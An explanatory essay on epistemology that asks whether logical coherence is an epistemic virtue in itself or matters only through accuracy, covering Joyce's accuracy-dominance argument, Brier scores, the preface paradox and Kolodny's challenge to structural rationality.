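# Is logical coherence an epistemic virtue in its own right, or does it matter only through accuracy?

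## What the question asks

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, including what makes one person's beliefs better than another's. Two common standards are that beliefs should be true and that they should fit with one another. These standards usually agree, because a person who believed only truths would never contradict himself. But real people believe plenty of falsehoods, so their beliefs can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

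Suppose Anna and Ben each hold ten beliefs, eight true and two false. Anna's beliefs could all have been true together, but Ben believes both that Diana, Princess of Wales, was murdered in Paris in 1997 and that she was not. One of those two beliefs must be false, and it is already counted among his two errors. Is Ben the worse thinker? If he is, something other than the number of true and false beliefs must explain why. If he is not, contradicting oneself is a fault only when it makes someone's beliefs less accurate.

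### Consistency, coherence and two things that resemble them

A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. For example, the beliefs that Paris is the capital of Spain and that Diana died in Spain are consistent, though both are false. The philosopher Niko Kolodny uses cases like this to object that a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false (reported in Daoust 2020).

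Two beliefs can be inconsistent in two ways, which logicians have distinguished since Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines contraries as propositions that cannot both be true but can both be false, and contradictories as propositions that can be neither both true nor both false. "Diana was murdered" and "Diana faked her death" are contraries, provided that both are about the same night. If she died in an ordinary car accident, both are false. Psychologists have put this pair to people in surveys of conspiracy belief. "Diana was murdered" and "Diana was not murdered" are contradictories. The difference affects how many of the beliefs are true. Ben, with his contradictory pair, has exactly one true belief and one false one whatever happened in Paris, whereas a person who accepts both conspiracy theories has at most one true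 belief. Three or more beliefs can also be inconsistent when no two of them conflict, as with "Either the driver or the guard lied", "the driver did not lie" and "the guard did not lie".

Coherence is a broader notion. A person's attitudes are coherent when they fit together at one time. These attitudes can be plain beliefs or credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability: a logical truth gets 1, a contradiction gets 0, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Worsnip's *Coherence* gives two examples of incoherent credences. One is credence 0.7 in a proposition and 0.4 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. The other is credence 0.7 in *p* but only 0.6 in "*p* or *q*", which must be true if *p* is.

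Worsnip calls clashes of this sort formal. Anyone can see the clash from the pattern alone, without knowing what *p* stands for, and on most views it holds whatever evidence the person has. He also notes that some writers call a combination "incoherent" only if it is irrational, while others use the word for any breach of the axioms and leave open whether the breach is irrational. The question here is open only in the second sense, because the first makes incoherence a fault by definition.

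Many epistemologists use "coherence" to mean something more demanding, which is more clearly called "mutual support". Worsnip gives the example of a cat with muddy paws. The belief that the cat has been outside fits the muddy paws better than the belief that it has stayed in, though neither combination is inconsistent, and the difference disappears if somebody has left a tub of mud in the kitchen. Judging mutual support therefore requires knowing what the beliefs are about and what else is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces several attempts to define it. A. C. Ewing (1934) required a consistent set in which each belief follows logically from the rest, but hardly any everyday set of beliefs meets that standard. C. I. Lewis (1946) required only that the rest make each belief more probable. If John was at the scene of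 a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and paid a large sum into his bank the next day, none of these facts follows from the other two, but each is likelier given the others, so the set passes Lewis's test and fails Ewing's. Laurence BonJour (1985) listed five criteria instead of a single formula, with logical consistency as the minimum and more coherence for sets with more and stronger inferential links between beliefs.

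The last notion, response consistency, is giving the same answer to the same question on different occasions, or in different wordings, with no new evidence in between. New evidence is excluded because changing one's mind after learning something is not a defect. A person who believes one thing on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday, without learning anything new, lacks response consistency but may never hold two conflicting beliefs at once.

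The four properties come apart, as these cases show.

| Case | Beliefs consistent | Credences coherent | Mutual support | Response consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes of each of 100 lottery tickets that it will lose, with credence 0.99 in each, and is certain that exactly one will win | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Believes that Diana's death was an accident and that her driver was drunk and speeding; has credence 0.7 in "accident" and 0.4 in "not an accident" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
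| Believes that Diana died in Paris, that copper conducts electricity and that George Eliot wrote more than six novels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says "accident" on Monday and "murder" on Tuesday, each time with beliefs and credences to match, and has learned nothing in between | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A standard example is a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. If high credence is enough for belief, a person can have faultless credences and still hold inconsistent beliefs, because they believe that each ticket will lose and that one will win. The example also shows that consistency and mutual support are not entirely separate. If 99 tickets have lost, the hundredth must win, so the beliefs that each ticket will lose count against each other. Ewing and BonJour made consistency part of their accounts of mutual support, so on their accounts an inconsistent set of beliefs never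 has full mutual support, although large parts of the set may.

### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy is how close beliefs or credences are to the truth. The usual way to measure it for plain beliefs is to count the true and false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives each true belief a positive score *R* (for "right"), each false belief a negative score −*W* (for "wrong"), and suspended judgment a score of zero, then adds the scores. The ratio of *W* to *R* expresses how much a person fears error compared with how much she wants truth. Anna and Ben each score 8*R* − 2*W*, so they tie whatever the ratio.

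Ben's two contradictory beliefs together score *R* − *W*, because one is true and the other is false. If a truth and an error weigh the same, the total is zero, the same as having no opinion about the murder. If errors weigh more, the total is below zero whichever belief is true, and Ben would have done better to suspend judgment on both. He can still tie with Anna, because she has errors of her own.

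Credences need a finer measure, because a credence of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong. The commonest is the Brier score. It takes the gap between each credence and the truth value of the proposition (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it, and adds the squares. It measures inaccuracy, so lower is better; some authors put a minus sign in front to turn it into a measure of accuracy. For a person with credence 0.7 that Diana was murdered and 0.4 that she was not, the sums are:

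If she was murdered: (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25

If she was not: (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85

Both methods score each belief or credence separately and then add up the scores, so a contradiction carries no penalty of its own. It can reduce accuracy only through the truth or falsity of the beliefs that make it up.

### Value, signs and requirements

The claim that coherence is "good in its own right" can mean several things, some of which are compatible with the view that only accuracy ultimately matters.

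Philosophers say that something has final value if it is good for its own sake, and derivative value if it is good because of its relation to something else. The most obvious such relation is that of a means to an end, as when helping people is good because it leads to the satisfaction of their needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* points out that there are others. A good result on a medical test is good news because it indicates health, even though it does not make the patient healthy. This kind of derivative value is called indicative value. Coherence might have either kind. It would be a means to truth if noticing a contradiction led people to look again and drop a false belief. It would be a sign of truth if agreement among beliefs from separate sources, like agreement among witnesses who have never met, made those beliefs more likely to be true.

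Sylvan's *Veritism Unswamped* describes a further relation, in which one thing is good because it is a fitting way to value another. Appreciating a beautiful thing, for example, is good because beauty is good, even though appreciation neither produces beauty nor serves as a test for it. On Sylvan's account, coherence is good in a similar way. A person who takes care to keep her beliefs coherent shows a commitment to getting things right, and that commitment is valuable because being right is valuable.

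This raises the more basic question of which epistemic values are fundamental. Epistemologists admire accuracy, rationality, justification, coherence and knowledge, but Sylvan doubts that all are equally basic, because we seem to admire some for the sake of others. Veritism is the view that true belief, or accuracy, is the only fundamental epistemic value. A rival view could treat knowledge as the fundamental value, or accept several fundamental values.

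On Sylvan's view, a veritist doesn't have to call Anna and Ben equally good thinkers. Coherence could make one of two equally accurate people the better thinker even if it owes all its value to accuracy. An analogy that Sylvan takes from Linda Zagzebski seems to count against this: a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. If coherence is only a means to true beliefs, it should likewise add nothing once a person has them. Sylvan replies with a parallel case. Alice does a kind deed because she values kindness, and Beatrice does the same deed as a publicity stunt. The benefit is equal, but Alice's act is worthier, even though what makes it worthier is its connection to kindness.

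In the comparison of Anna and Ben, a virtue is independent if it makes a thinker epistemically better even when accuracy is the same. Such a virtue need not have final value, but its worth cannot lie entirely in the extra truths it brings.

A requirement is different from a value. A structural requirement is a proposed rule of rationality that forbids a combination of attitudes whatever the evidence for each. Philosophers usually read such rules as "wide-scope", which Worsnip explains as meaning that a person can comply by giving up any one of the clashing attitudes. Ben would satisfy the rule against contradiction by dropping either belief about Diana, including the true one. Which one he should drop depends on his evidence, not on the rule. Someone could also agree that rationality forbids Ben's pair of beliefs, but doubt that anyone has a reason to follow the rule and ask what is so bad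 about breaking it. Daoust compares etiquette, whose rules demand politeness even from people who may have no reason to be polite.

### What counts as an epistemic virtue

The word "virtue" can apply to a person or to a set of beliefs. In a person, it means a lasting quality of mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual virtue* (2018) describes intellectual virtues as qualities that make someone an excellent thinker, and distinguishes two schools. Virtue reliabilists define them as stable dispositions that reliably produce true beliefs. Virtue responsibilists focus on character traits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* gives conscientiousness and open-mindedness as examples. The choice between these schools partly settles the question. A strict reliabilist counts a habit of avoiding contradiction as a virtue only if it tends to produce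 true beliefs. A responsibilist can admire a person for caring whether her opinions fit together before knowing how many of them are true.

A virtue of a set of beliefs or credences is a respect in which the set is good. A careless person's beliefs can be consistent by luck, because she happens never to have formed two opinions that conflict, and a very careful person may hold a contradiction she hasn't noticed. If Ben's pair of beliefs about Diana is a fault at all, it is a fault in his beliefs. To conclude that he is a worse thinker, we would also have to assume that the pair comes from some lasting weakness, such as a habit of not checking new opinions against old ones.

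### Four views

Some philosophers hold that coherence matters only through accuracy. Their main argument, accuracy dominance, is that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the world turns out. Others hold that coherence is a requirement of rationality or valuable in itself, so that someone who combines incoherent beliefs has gone wrong even if the combination hasn't lost them any true beliefs. A third view is that coherence matters as a sign of truth, because beliefs or reports that agree are, under the right conditions, more likely to be true. A fourth is that people with limited time, memory and computing power should often put up with some incoherence when removing it would make their beliefs less accurate.

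One person can hold several of these views. A veritist can treat agreement among witnesses as a sign of truth and also advise a busy doctor to live with a contradiction she has no time to resolve. But a veritist cannot accept that coherence has final value.

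## The view that coherence matters only through accuracy

Veritists hold that a contradiction is a fault only if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate. Incoherent people tend to be wrong more often, but some are right more often than coherent people, so this tendency isn't enough to show that incoherence is always a fault. Veritists' best argument is that incoherent credences are always less accurate than they need to be, and that a person can discover this about her own credences without learning anything new about the world.

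An older argument for coherent credences, the Dutch book argument, is that incoherent credences can lead someone to accept bets that are sure to lose money. Suppose Carl has credence 0.8 that Diana was murdered and 0.6 that she faked her death, and will pay up to 80p and 60p for bets that return £1 if he is right. If a bookmaker sells him both bets at those prices, he spends £1.40 and gets back at most £1, because only one of the bets can pay out. Critics objected that a sure loss of money has no bearing on whether someone's beliefs are true. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, also thought that the argument could not explain what is wrong with incoherent credences as opinions about the world, so he looked for a similar argument in which the person loses accuracy instead of money.

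### The dominance theorem

Few epistemologists dispute that people should try to believe truths and avoid believing falsehoods, and Joyce started from this norm. In his version for credences, a rational person tries to hold the credences that, in her best judgment, are likely to be at least as accurate as any others she could adopt. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is always 1 or 0, so a credence is more accurate the closer it is to that value. He takes the distinction between guessing and estimating from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A guess that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten at-bats is just as wrong if he gets three as if he gets ten, but an estimate of two is much better if he gets three than if he gets ten.

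He did not choose a single measure of inaccuracy. He laid down six conditions that he thought any reasonable measure must meet.

| Condition | What it demands of a measure of inaccuracy |
|---|---|
| Structure | Inaccuracy is never negative, changes smoothly as credences change, and grows without limit as credences move away from the truth values |
| Extensionality | Only the credences and the truth values matter, not how informative or well justified the opinions are |
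| Dominance | Moving one credence closer to the truth, with the others fixed, always reduces inaccuracy |
| Normality | If the gaps between credences and truth values are the same in two situations, so is the inaccuracy |
| Weak Convexity | If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate |
| Symmetry | If two sets are equally inaccurate, a compromise that leans towards one is as inaccurate as a compromise that leans equally far towards the other |

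Joyce then proved that, on any measure that meets these conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is less inaccurate whatever the facts are. If *I*(*c*, *w*) is the inaccuracy of credences *c* in world *w*, then for every incoherent *c* there is a coherent *d* such that *I*(*d*, *w*) < *I*(*c*, *w*) for every possible *w*.

The Brier score meets all six conditions, and Carl's credences illustrate the theorem. If Diana was murdered, his score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. The table compares his scores with those for two other pairs of credences.

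| What happened | Carl: 0.8 and 0.6 | Halfway: 0.7 and 0.5 | Coherent: 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was murdered | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| She faked her death | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Lower scores are better, so credences of 0.6 and 0.4 beat Carl's in all three cases. He could do this calculation without knowing how Diana died.

A graph shows why. Carl's credences are the point (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is his credence that Diana was murdered and the second is his credence that she faked her death. The three possible outcomes are also points: (1, 0) if she was murdered, (0, 1) if she faked her death and (0, 0) if neither happened. The Brier score is the squared distance from Carl's point to the point for the actual outcome. Coherent credences fill the triangle between the three outcomes, because the two claims cannot both be true and so the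 credences in them can add up to no more than 1. Carl's point is outside the triangle. If he moves to the nearest point in it, (0.6, 0.4), he gets closer to all three corners. By Pythagoras, his score falls by at least the square of the distance he moves, which is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It falls by exactly 0.08 if Diana was murdered or faked her death, and by more if neither happened.

Credences in a claim and its negation can also be incoherent because they sum to less than 1. Joyce gives the example of credence 0.6 in the claim and 0.2 in its negation. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are more accurate whether the claim is true or false.

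Someone who rejects one of the six conditions can resist the conclusion. Suppose we measured inaccuracy by adding up the gaps instead of their squares. Carl would score 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4 in the three cases, and credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0. These would tie with Carl's in the first two cases and beat them in the third, but no coherent credences would beat his in all three. Joyce notes that this measure breaks the Symmetry condition, but a critic might conclude that Symmetry is too strong.

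Another reason to prefer squared gaps is that plain gaps can give a person a reason to become certain without new evidence. Suppose a person has credence 0.7 that it will rain. If plain gaps measured inaccuracy, she would expect a gap of 0.42 from her own credence and only 0.30 from credence 1. With squared gaps, she expects 0.21 from credence 0.7 and 0.30 from credence 1. Epistemologists call a measure strictly proper if a person with coherent credences always expects her own credences to score best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, strictly proper measures are now the usual choice in arguments of this kind. Joyce avoided starting from expected accuracy in 1998 because he thought that expectations make sense only for people whose credences are already coherent, and coherence was what he wanted to justify.

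Calibration is another possible measure of accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if 70% of the claims to which she gives credence 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other credence. Joyce objects with an example in which two claims are true and two are false. A forecaster who gives every claim 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives the true claims 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 is slightly less well calibrated, even though all four of her credences are closer to the truth. Measures like this therefore violate the Dominance condition.

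Accepting the theorem does not commit anyone to veritism. Joyce himself calls accuracy one virtue among many, alongside others such as simplicity, good justification and internal coherence. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson go further and argue that the history of science contains many counterexamples to the claim that the standard scoring rules measure epistemic value. But a veritist can use the theorem to criticise incoherent credences without treating coherence as a second value.

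### Getting part of the way to coherence

Nobody has perfectly coherent credences. A person with opinions about hundreds of election results and their effects on prices would have to calculate perfectly to make them all obey the probability axioms. If her accuracy improved only once she was fully coherent, the theorem would be of little use to her.

De Bona and Staffel (2017) showed in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that partial repairs can help too. For suitable measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. If Carl moves only halfway to 0.6 and 0.4, for example, his credences are 0.7 and 0.5, which still add up to more than 1. But he does better than before in every case, as the middle column of the table shows, and the same is true of any other point on the straight line between his original credences and 0.6 and 0.4. His guaranteed betting loss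 also falls, from 40p to 20p. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek reports a general result of this sort from Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, that some nudge towards coherence both makes a person more accurate and reduces the amount a bookmaker is certain to win from her. Konek thinks Staffel's argument needs a small change.

Moving closer to coherence can make credences less accurate. Credences of 0.3 in "murdered" and 0.75 in "faked" add up to 1.05, so they are much closer to coherence than Carl's. But if Diana was murdered, their inaccuracy score is about 1.05, while Carl's is 0.40. De Bona and Staffel accept this. They hold that being more accurate is better and that being less incoherent is better, and that these claims are compatible but not equivalent.

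A veritist who uses the Brier score can still say that the degree of incoherence measures how much accuracy a person is certain to be missing. The squared distance from Carl's credences to the nearest coherent ones is 0.08, and no alternative guarantees him a larger improvement. Halfway between the two, the squared distance to the coherent credences is 0.02.

It is harder to say whether being less incoherent makes someone a better thinker. Boris Babic (2021) objects that learning can push an incoherent person further from coherence, even if she updates her credences by the standard Bayesian method. This depends on the data she comes across, so how she ranks against other incoherent people is partly a matter of luck. A veritist may not mind, since accuracy also depends on luck. But the dominance argument was attractive because the fault it identified did not depend on how things turned out.

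### Incoherent people who are more accurate

Dominance compares an incoherent person's credences with an alternative she could have had, so it doesn't show that she is less accurate than every coherent person. Suppose Ella has credence 0.55 that Diana was murdered and 0.5 that she faked her death, while Finn has credences of 1 and 0. Only Finn is coherent. If both claims are false, Ella's inaccuracy score is 0.3025 + 0.25 = 0.5525 and Finn's is 1.00, so Ella is much more accurate. Credences of 0.525 and 0.475 would have been more accurate than Ella's in every possible case, but the guaranteed improvement is only 0.00125. No alternative offers Finn a guaranteed improvement, even though his credences are much less accurate than Ella's in this case.

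So Ella can infer from her incoherence that some other credences, close to her own, would have been a little more accurate in every case. But her incoherence does not show that she knows less than Finn, or that his credences would be better for her.

The guarantee also depends on which cases are possible. The table for Carl leaves out the case in which Diana was murdered and also faked her death that night, because the two claims cannot both be true. If we included it, Carl would score 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 and the coherent credences would score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, so they would no longer beat his in every case. These two claims obviously conflict, but in mathematics a person may not know that two conjectures do. She then cannot work out that her credences are less accurate than they could be until somebody proves the conflict.

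### Plain beliefs and the preface paradox

The same test gives a different result for plain beliefs. In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) imagines a scholar who cares only about believing truths and not believing falsehoods. Her beliefs are scored as they were for Anna and Ben, and a set of beliefs fails the test if some other set never scores worse and sometimes scores better.

Suppose a true belief scores +1 and a false one −2. Ben's contradictory pair then always scores −1, while suspending judgment scores 0, so the pair fails the test. Believing two contraries is at least as bad. The pair "murdered" and "faked her death" scores −1 if one is true and −4 if neither is.

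The result depends on how much weight a person gives to avoiding error. If a falsehood is as bad as a truth is good, Ben's pair ties with suspending judgment and passes. The test still rules out contraries, which score 0 or −2. If truths weighed more than falsehoods, believing both sides of every question would be better than having no opinion. Easwaran finds this strange enough that he assumes falsehoods weigh at least as much as truths. He argues that this is a matter of terminology, because we identify an attitude as belief partly by the norms that apply to it. Anyone who doubts that has to accept that, for a veritist, the ban on contradictions depends on a preference for avoiding error.

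Accuracy also supports a norm about logical consequences. Suppose someone believes that a foreign agent murdered Diana but has no opinion on whether anyone murdered her. If they replaced that belief with the belief that Diana was murdered, they would score the same if a foreign agent did it or if nobody did, and better if somebody else did. So a person's beliefs fail the test unless they believe whatever each of those beliefs entails.

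With larger sets of beliefs, inconsistent beliefs can be more accurate than consistent ones. In the lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, a person who believes of every ticket that it will lose has 99 true beliefs and one false one, so she scores 99 − 2 = 97 whichever ticket wins. Suspending judgment on all the tickets would score 0. If she suspended judgment on just one ticket, her remaining beliefs would be consistent, but she would score 99 if that ticket won and only 96 if any other did.

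At least one of *n* inconsistent beliefs is false, so with these scores the best possible total is (*n* − 1) − 2. This is above zero only if *n* is at least 4. The more weight someone gives to avoiding error, the larger an inconsistent set must be before its total can be above zero.

The preface paradox is a more realistic example. An author has researched her book carefully and believes every claim in it. She also knows that every earlier book on the subject contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers must contain at least one. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the statement in the preface is false.

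Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95. Believing one of them has an expected score of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The preface's claim that at least one is false therefore has a probability of about 0.994, and believing it has an expected score of about 0.98. The author can choose among several sets of beliefs.

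| What she believes | Can all of it be true? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims and the preface | No | about 86.0 |
| 99 of the claims and the preface | Yes | about 85.1 |
| All 100 claims but not the preface | Yes | 85.0 |
| None of it | Yes | 0 |

The inconsistent set has the highest expected score. If a claim has probability *x*, believing it has an expected score of *x* − 2(1 − *x*) = 3*x* − 2, which is above zero when *x* is more than 2/3. All 101 beliefs pass that threshold, so dropping any of them lowers the expected score. Therefore, no other set of opinions on these 101 propositions dominates hers, because a set that never scored worse and sometimes scored better would have a higher expected score.

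Easwaran concludes that rational beliefs can be inconsistent as a whole, as long as no two of them conflict. He and Branden Fitelson argue for this at greater length in a paper. Other philosophers have answered the paradox by insisting on consistency, but they then have to say which of the author's beliefs she should give up, even though each is very likely to be true.

Defenders of consistency can point out that, under Easwaran's solution, the author can no longer reason freely from everything she believes. If she combined all 100 claims into one long claim, it would have a probability of 0.006, and believing it would have an expected score of about −1.98. She can combine seven claims and stay above the 2/3 threshold, but not eight. A person with inconsistent beliefs therefore has to keep track of how many uncertain premises she uses. Consistency alone wouldn't remove the problem, though.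 An author who never wrote the preface would have consistent beliefs, and the long claim would still almost certainly be false.

For a veritist, then, some familiar norms of coherence survive and others don't.

| Norm | Does accuracy support it? |
|---|---|
| Credences should obey the probability axioms | Yes, if inaccuracy measures meet conditions like Joyce's |
| Nobody should believe both a claim and its negation | Yes, if a falsehood costs more than a truth is worth |
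| People should believe whatever any single belief of theirs entails | Yes |
| All of a person's beliefs should be consistent together | No |
| People should believe whatever their beliefs jointly entail | No |

So Ben and the author have both contradicted themselves, but the veritist criticises only Ben.

### When better credences go against the evidence

The dominance argument seems to ignore evidence. Suppose Carl knows that there is a 20% chance of rain tomorrow, and has credence 0.2 in rain but only 0.7 in no rain. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would be more accurate whether or not it rains. Their squared errors add up to 1.125 if it rains and 0.125 if it doesn't, while his add up to 1.13 and 0.13. Yet they overstate the chance of rain. Every other pair that dominates Carl's also gets that chance wrong, because if he keeps 0.2 for rain, any change to his other credence makes him more accurate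 in one kind of weather and less accurate in the other.

In *Accuracy and Evidence*, Pettigrew (2013) discusses the objection that credences should match the evidence as well as be accurate. One version treats evidence as a side constraint, which limits the credences a person may choose before accuracy is considered. The evidence may then rule out all the credences that dominate the person's own, meaning those that are more accurate however the world turns out. If the person may not adopt any of them, it is unclear why their existence should count against the credences the person has.

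A veritist can reply that dominance reveals a fault without telling the person how to correct it. Easwaran makes this point about plain beliefs: a person whose beliefs are dominated may need to move to some entirely different set. Carl should move to 0.2 and 0.8. These credences don't dominate his, because they score 1.28 if it rains. But he can work out the expected scores from the 20% chance of rain:

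Carl's credences, 0.2 and 0.7: 0.2 × 1.13 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.330

The dominating credences, 0.25 and 0.75: 0.2 × 1.125 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.325

The credences that match the chances, 0.2 and 0.8: 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.320

The credences that fit the evidence have the best expected accuracy, so in this case the veritist doesn't need a separate goal of matching the evidence. But the reply needs a further principle, that people should use known chances to work out what to expect. It is also less convincing when the evidence isn't a chance, as with a witness statement or an old photograph. And someone like Kolodny, who thinks norms for single beliefs explain the apparent norms of coherence, could say that Carl's only mistake was to have credence 0.7 in dry weather when his evidence supported 0.8.

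### Buying truths with a contradiction

If coherence matters only as a means to accuracy, it should stop mattering whenever incoherence is the better means. Phillips (2015), in *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements*, tests this with a story in which a mad scientist offers someone a drug that will greatly improve his powers of deduction. He can have it only if a brain scanner detects that he believes that seven is prime and also believes that it is not.

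Suppose the drug would let him work out 50 new truths, and that he scores +1 for each true belief and −2 for each false one. If he refuses, he believes only that seven is prime and scores 1. If he accepts, he scores 50 + 1 − 2 = 49. Someone who cared only about having accurate beliefs would apparently take the drug. But most people feel that there is something wrong with believing a contradiction, whatever the reward.

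Phillips sees three possible responses. We can change the goal of simply having as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible. We can accept that the rule against contradictions has exceptions. Or we can give up the veritist's explanation and say that the rule doesn't get its force from accuracy.

Phillips prefers to change the goal by asking which sets of beliefs count as possible. The best set contains the 50 new truths and the belief that seven is prime, without the contradiction, and it scores 51. The scientist's offer looks like the best option only if we count the set he offers as possible and this one as impossible. Phillips suggests that rationality requires the beliefs a person could reach by reasoning well from his evidence, even if he isn't clever enough to do it. On this view, the man should work out the 50 truths for himself. If he can't, he falls short of the ideal,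 but the ideal doesn't require him to believe a contradiction. Phillips compares this to checkers, where the aim is to remove the opponent's pieces, but sweeping them onto the floor doesn't count as winning.

The reply is weaker if the scientist offers new evidence instead of a drug, because people can't deduce evidence they don't have. Phillips answers that rationality doesn't require people to get evidence by any means necessary, so accepting the offer still isn't a legitimate move. But the veritist then has to explain why only some ways of getting true beliefs are legitimate. One explanation is that good reasoning usually leads to truth, but in this case accepting the offer leads to more truth. If good reasoning matters even when it leads to fewer truths, then accuracy isn't the only thing that matters.

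The philosopher Michael Caie's counterexample, which Phillips also discusses, needs no drug or reward. Let *P* be the claim "John's credence in *P* is at most 0.5", so that *P* is true if his credence in it is 0.5 or lower and false if it is higher. John's best coherent choice is credence 0.5 in both *P* and its negation, which makes *P* true and scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If he instead has credence 0.5 in *P* and 0 in its negation, his credences are incoherent, but *P* is still true and he scores only 0.25.

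This does not refute Joyce's theorem. For fixed truth values, credences of 0.75 and 0.25 are more accurate than John's incoherent pair, with an inaccuracy of 0.125 against 0.25 if *P* is true and 1.125 against 1.25 if *P* is false. But if John adopted them, his credence in *P* would be above 0.5, so *P* would be false and his inaccuracy would be 1.125. The theorem compares the accuracy of different credences about the same facts, whereas here changing John's credences changes whether *P* is true. The same can happen without self-reference, for example if an athlete's confidence that she will succeed makes her careless and causes her to fail.

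Veritists can respond by distinguishing how good a set of beliefs is from whether it would be a good idea to acquire it. Even after taking the drug, the man's beliefs are worse than they would be without the contradiction, because 49 is less than 51. Dominance explains that fault. It doesn't follow that he should have refused the drug, since the better set was never available to him. John's case is harder to treat this way, because the credences that dominate his are more accurate only while he doesn't hold them.

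A veritist can also treat coherence as a rule that nearly always improves accuracy, and accept the exceptions. This veritist has to say that the man in the mad scientist's laboratory who believes the contradiction has made the better choice. Phillips thinks people may have learned the rule from ordinary cases and apply it too widely, though he still feels that anyone who breaks it is open to some criticism. The exceptions would matter more if people with limited time and memory often had to choose between coherence and accuracy.

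## The view that coherence is a requirement or a value in its own right

Most people think something has gone wrong when a man believes both that seven is prime and that it is not, even if he gained 50 true beliefs by doing so. Some philosophers agree, and hold that contradicting oneself is a fault in itself, which no gain in accuracy removes. They disagree about what kind of fault it is. Some say that the man has broken a rule of rationality. Others argue from the nature of belief that nobody can knowingly go on believing both halves of a contradiction. A third group says that thinkers whose beliefs fit together have something good that he lacks.

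### Rules about combinations

Daoust (2022), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, imagines Linda, who believes both that she is a bank teller and that she is not. We can see that Linda has gone wrong without knowing anything about her job or her evidence. By contrast, someone who denies that humans are changing the climate, although she knows the experts say they are, may have consistent beliefs and sincerely think the evidence supports her.

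In *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, Worsnip holds that the two women make different kinds of mistake. The climate denier lacks substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons one has, and for beliefs those reasons are mainly evidence. Linda lacks structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. Worsnip calls himself a dualist because he thinks neither kind of rationality reduces to the other.

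John Broome, a leading defender of structural requirements, examines them one at a time and says he has no general method for identifying them. Daoust counts at least 25 in the literature. One forbids believing both a claim and its negation. Another requires anyone who believes that her evidence decisively supports a claim to believe the claim. Others apply to plans and preferences. In one of Worsnip's examples of incoherence, a philosopher prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article.

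Worsnip thinks that this philosopher fails in the same way as someone with contradictory beliefs. If so, veritism has a problem, because preferences don't seem to be true or false. Inaccuracy then can't be what is wrong with the philosopher's preferences, and it may not be all that is wrong with Ben's beliefs.

On this view Ben has broken a rule that Anna has kept, even though they are equally accurate. But it doesn't follow that Ben is epistemically worse. Worsnip points out that an epistemic requirement, in the strict sense, must be justified by its connection with truth or knowledge. He thinks structural requirements have no such justification and prefers not to call them epistemic. Broome believes people have a reason to obey them but has not found an argument for this that satisfies him.

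### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny doubts that these rules exist. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he uses "Myth of Formal Coherence" for the idea that there are requirements to have coherent beliefs and intentions as such. His challenge can be applied to Ben.

1. Ben believes that Diana was murdered and also that she was not.
2. No evidence could support both beliefs well enough. If it makes murder 10% likely, it makes the opposite 90% likely, and since the two always add up to 100%, at most one can be more likely than not.
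3. So Ben has at least one belief that his evidence doesn't support.
4. Believing something without enough evidence is a fault in any case, whatever else a person believes.
5. That fault explains what is wrong with Ben. Anyone who adds a second fault, incoherence, has counted one mistake twice.

It would be like fining a driver for speeding and then fining him again for breaking at least one traffic law.

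Other philosophers, including Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, have made similar claims about a range of structural requirements. According to the Guarantee Hypothesis, Worsnip's name for the general claim, every incoherent combination of attitudes includes at least one that goes against the person's reasons, whatever those reasons are. If this is true, rules of coherence never forbid anything that a person's reasons allow.

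Kolodny then has to explain why so many people believe in the rules. He offers an error theory, an account of how people come to hold a mistaken view. He argues that people with incoherent attitudes have always failed to respond correctly to some reason, and that we mistake this failure for a failure of coherence. The mistake is easy to make because we can often tell that someone has gone wrong without knowing where. A person who has never studied the crash in Paris can't say which of Ben's beliefs lacks support. She can say only that the two don't fit together, so her complaint seems to be about the pair.

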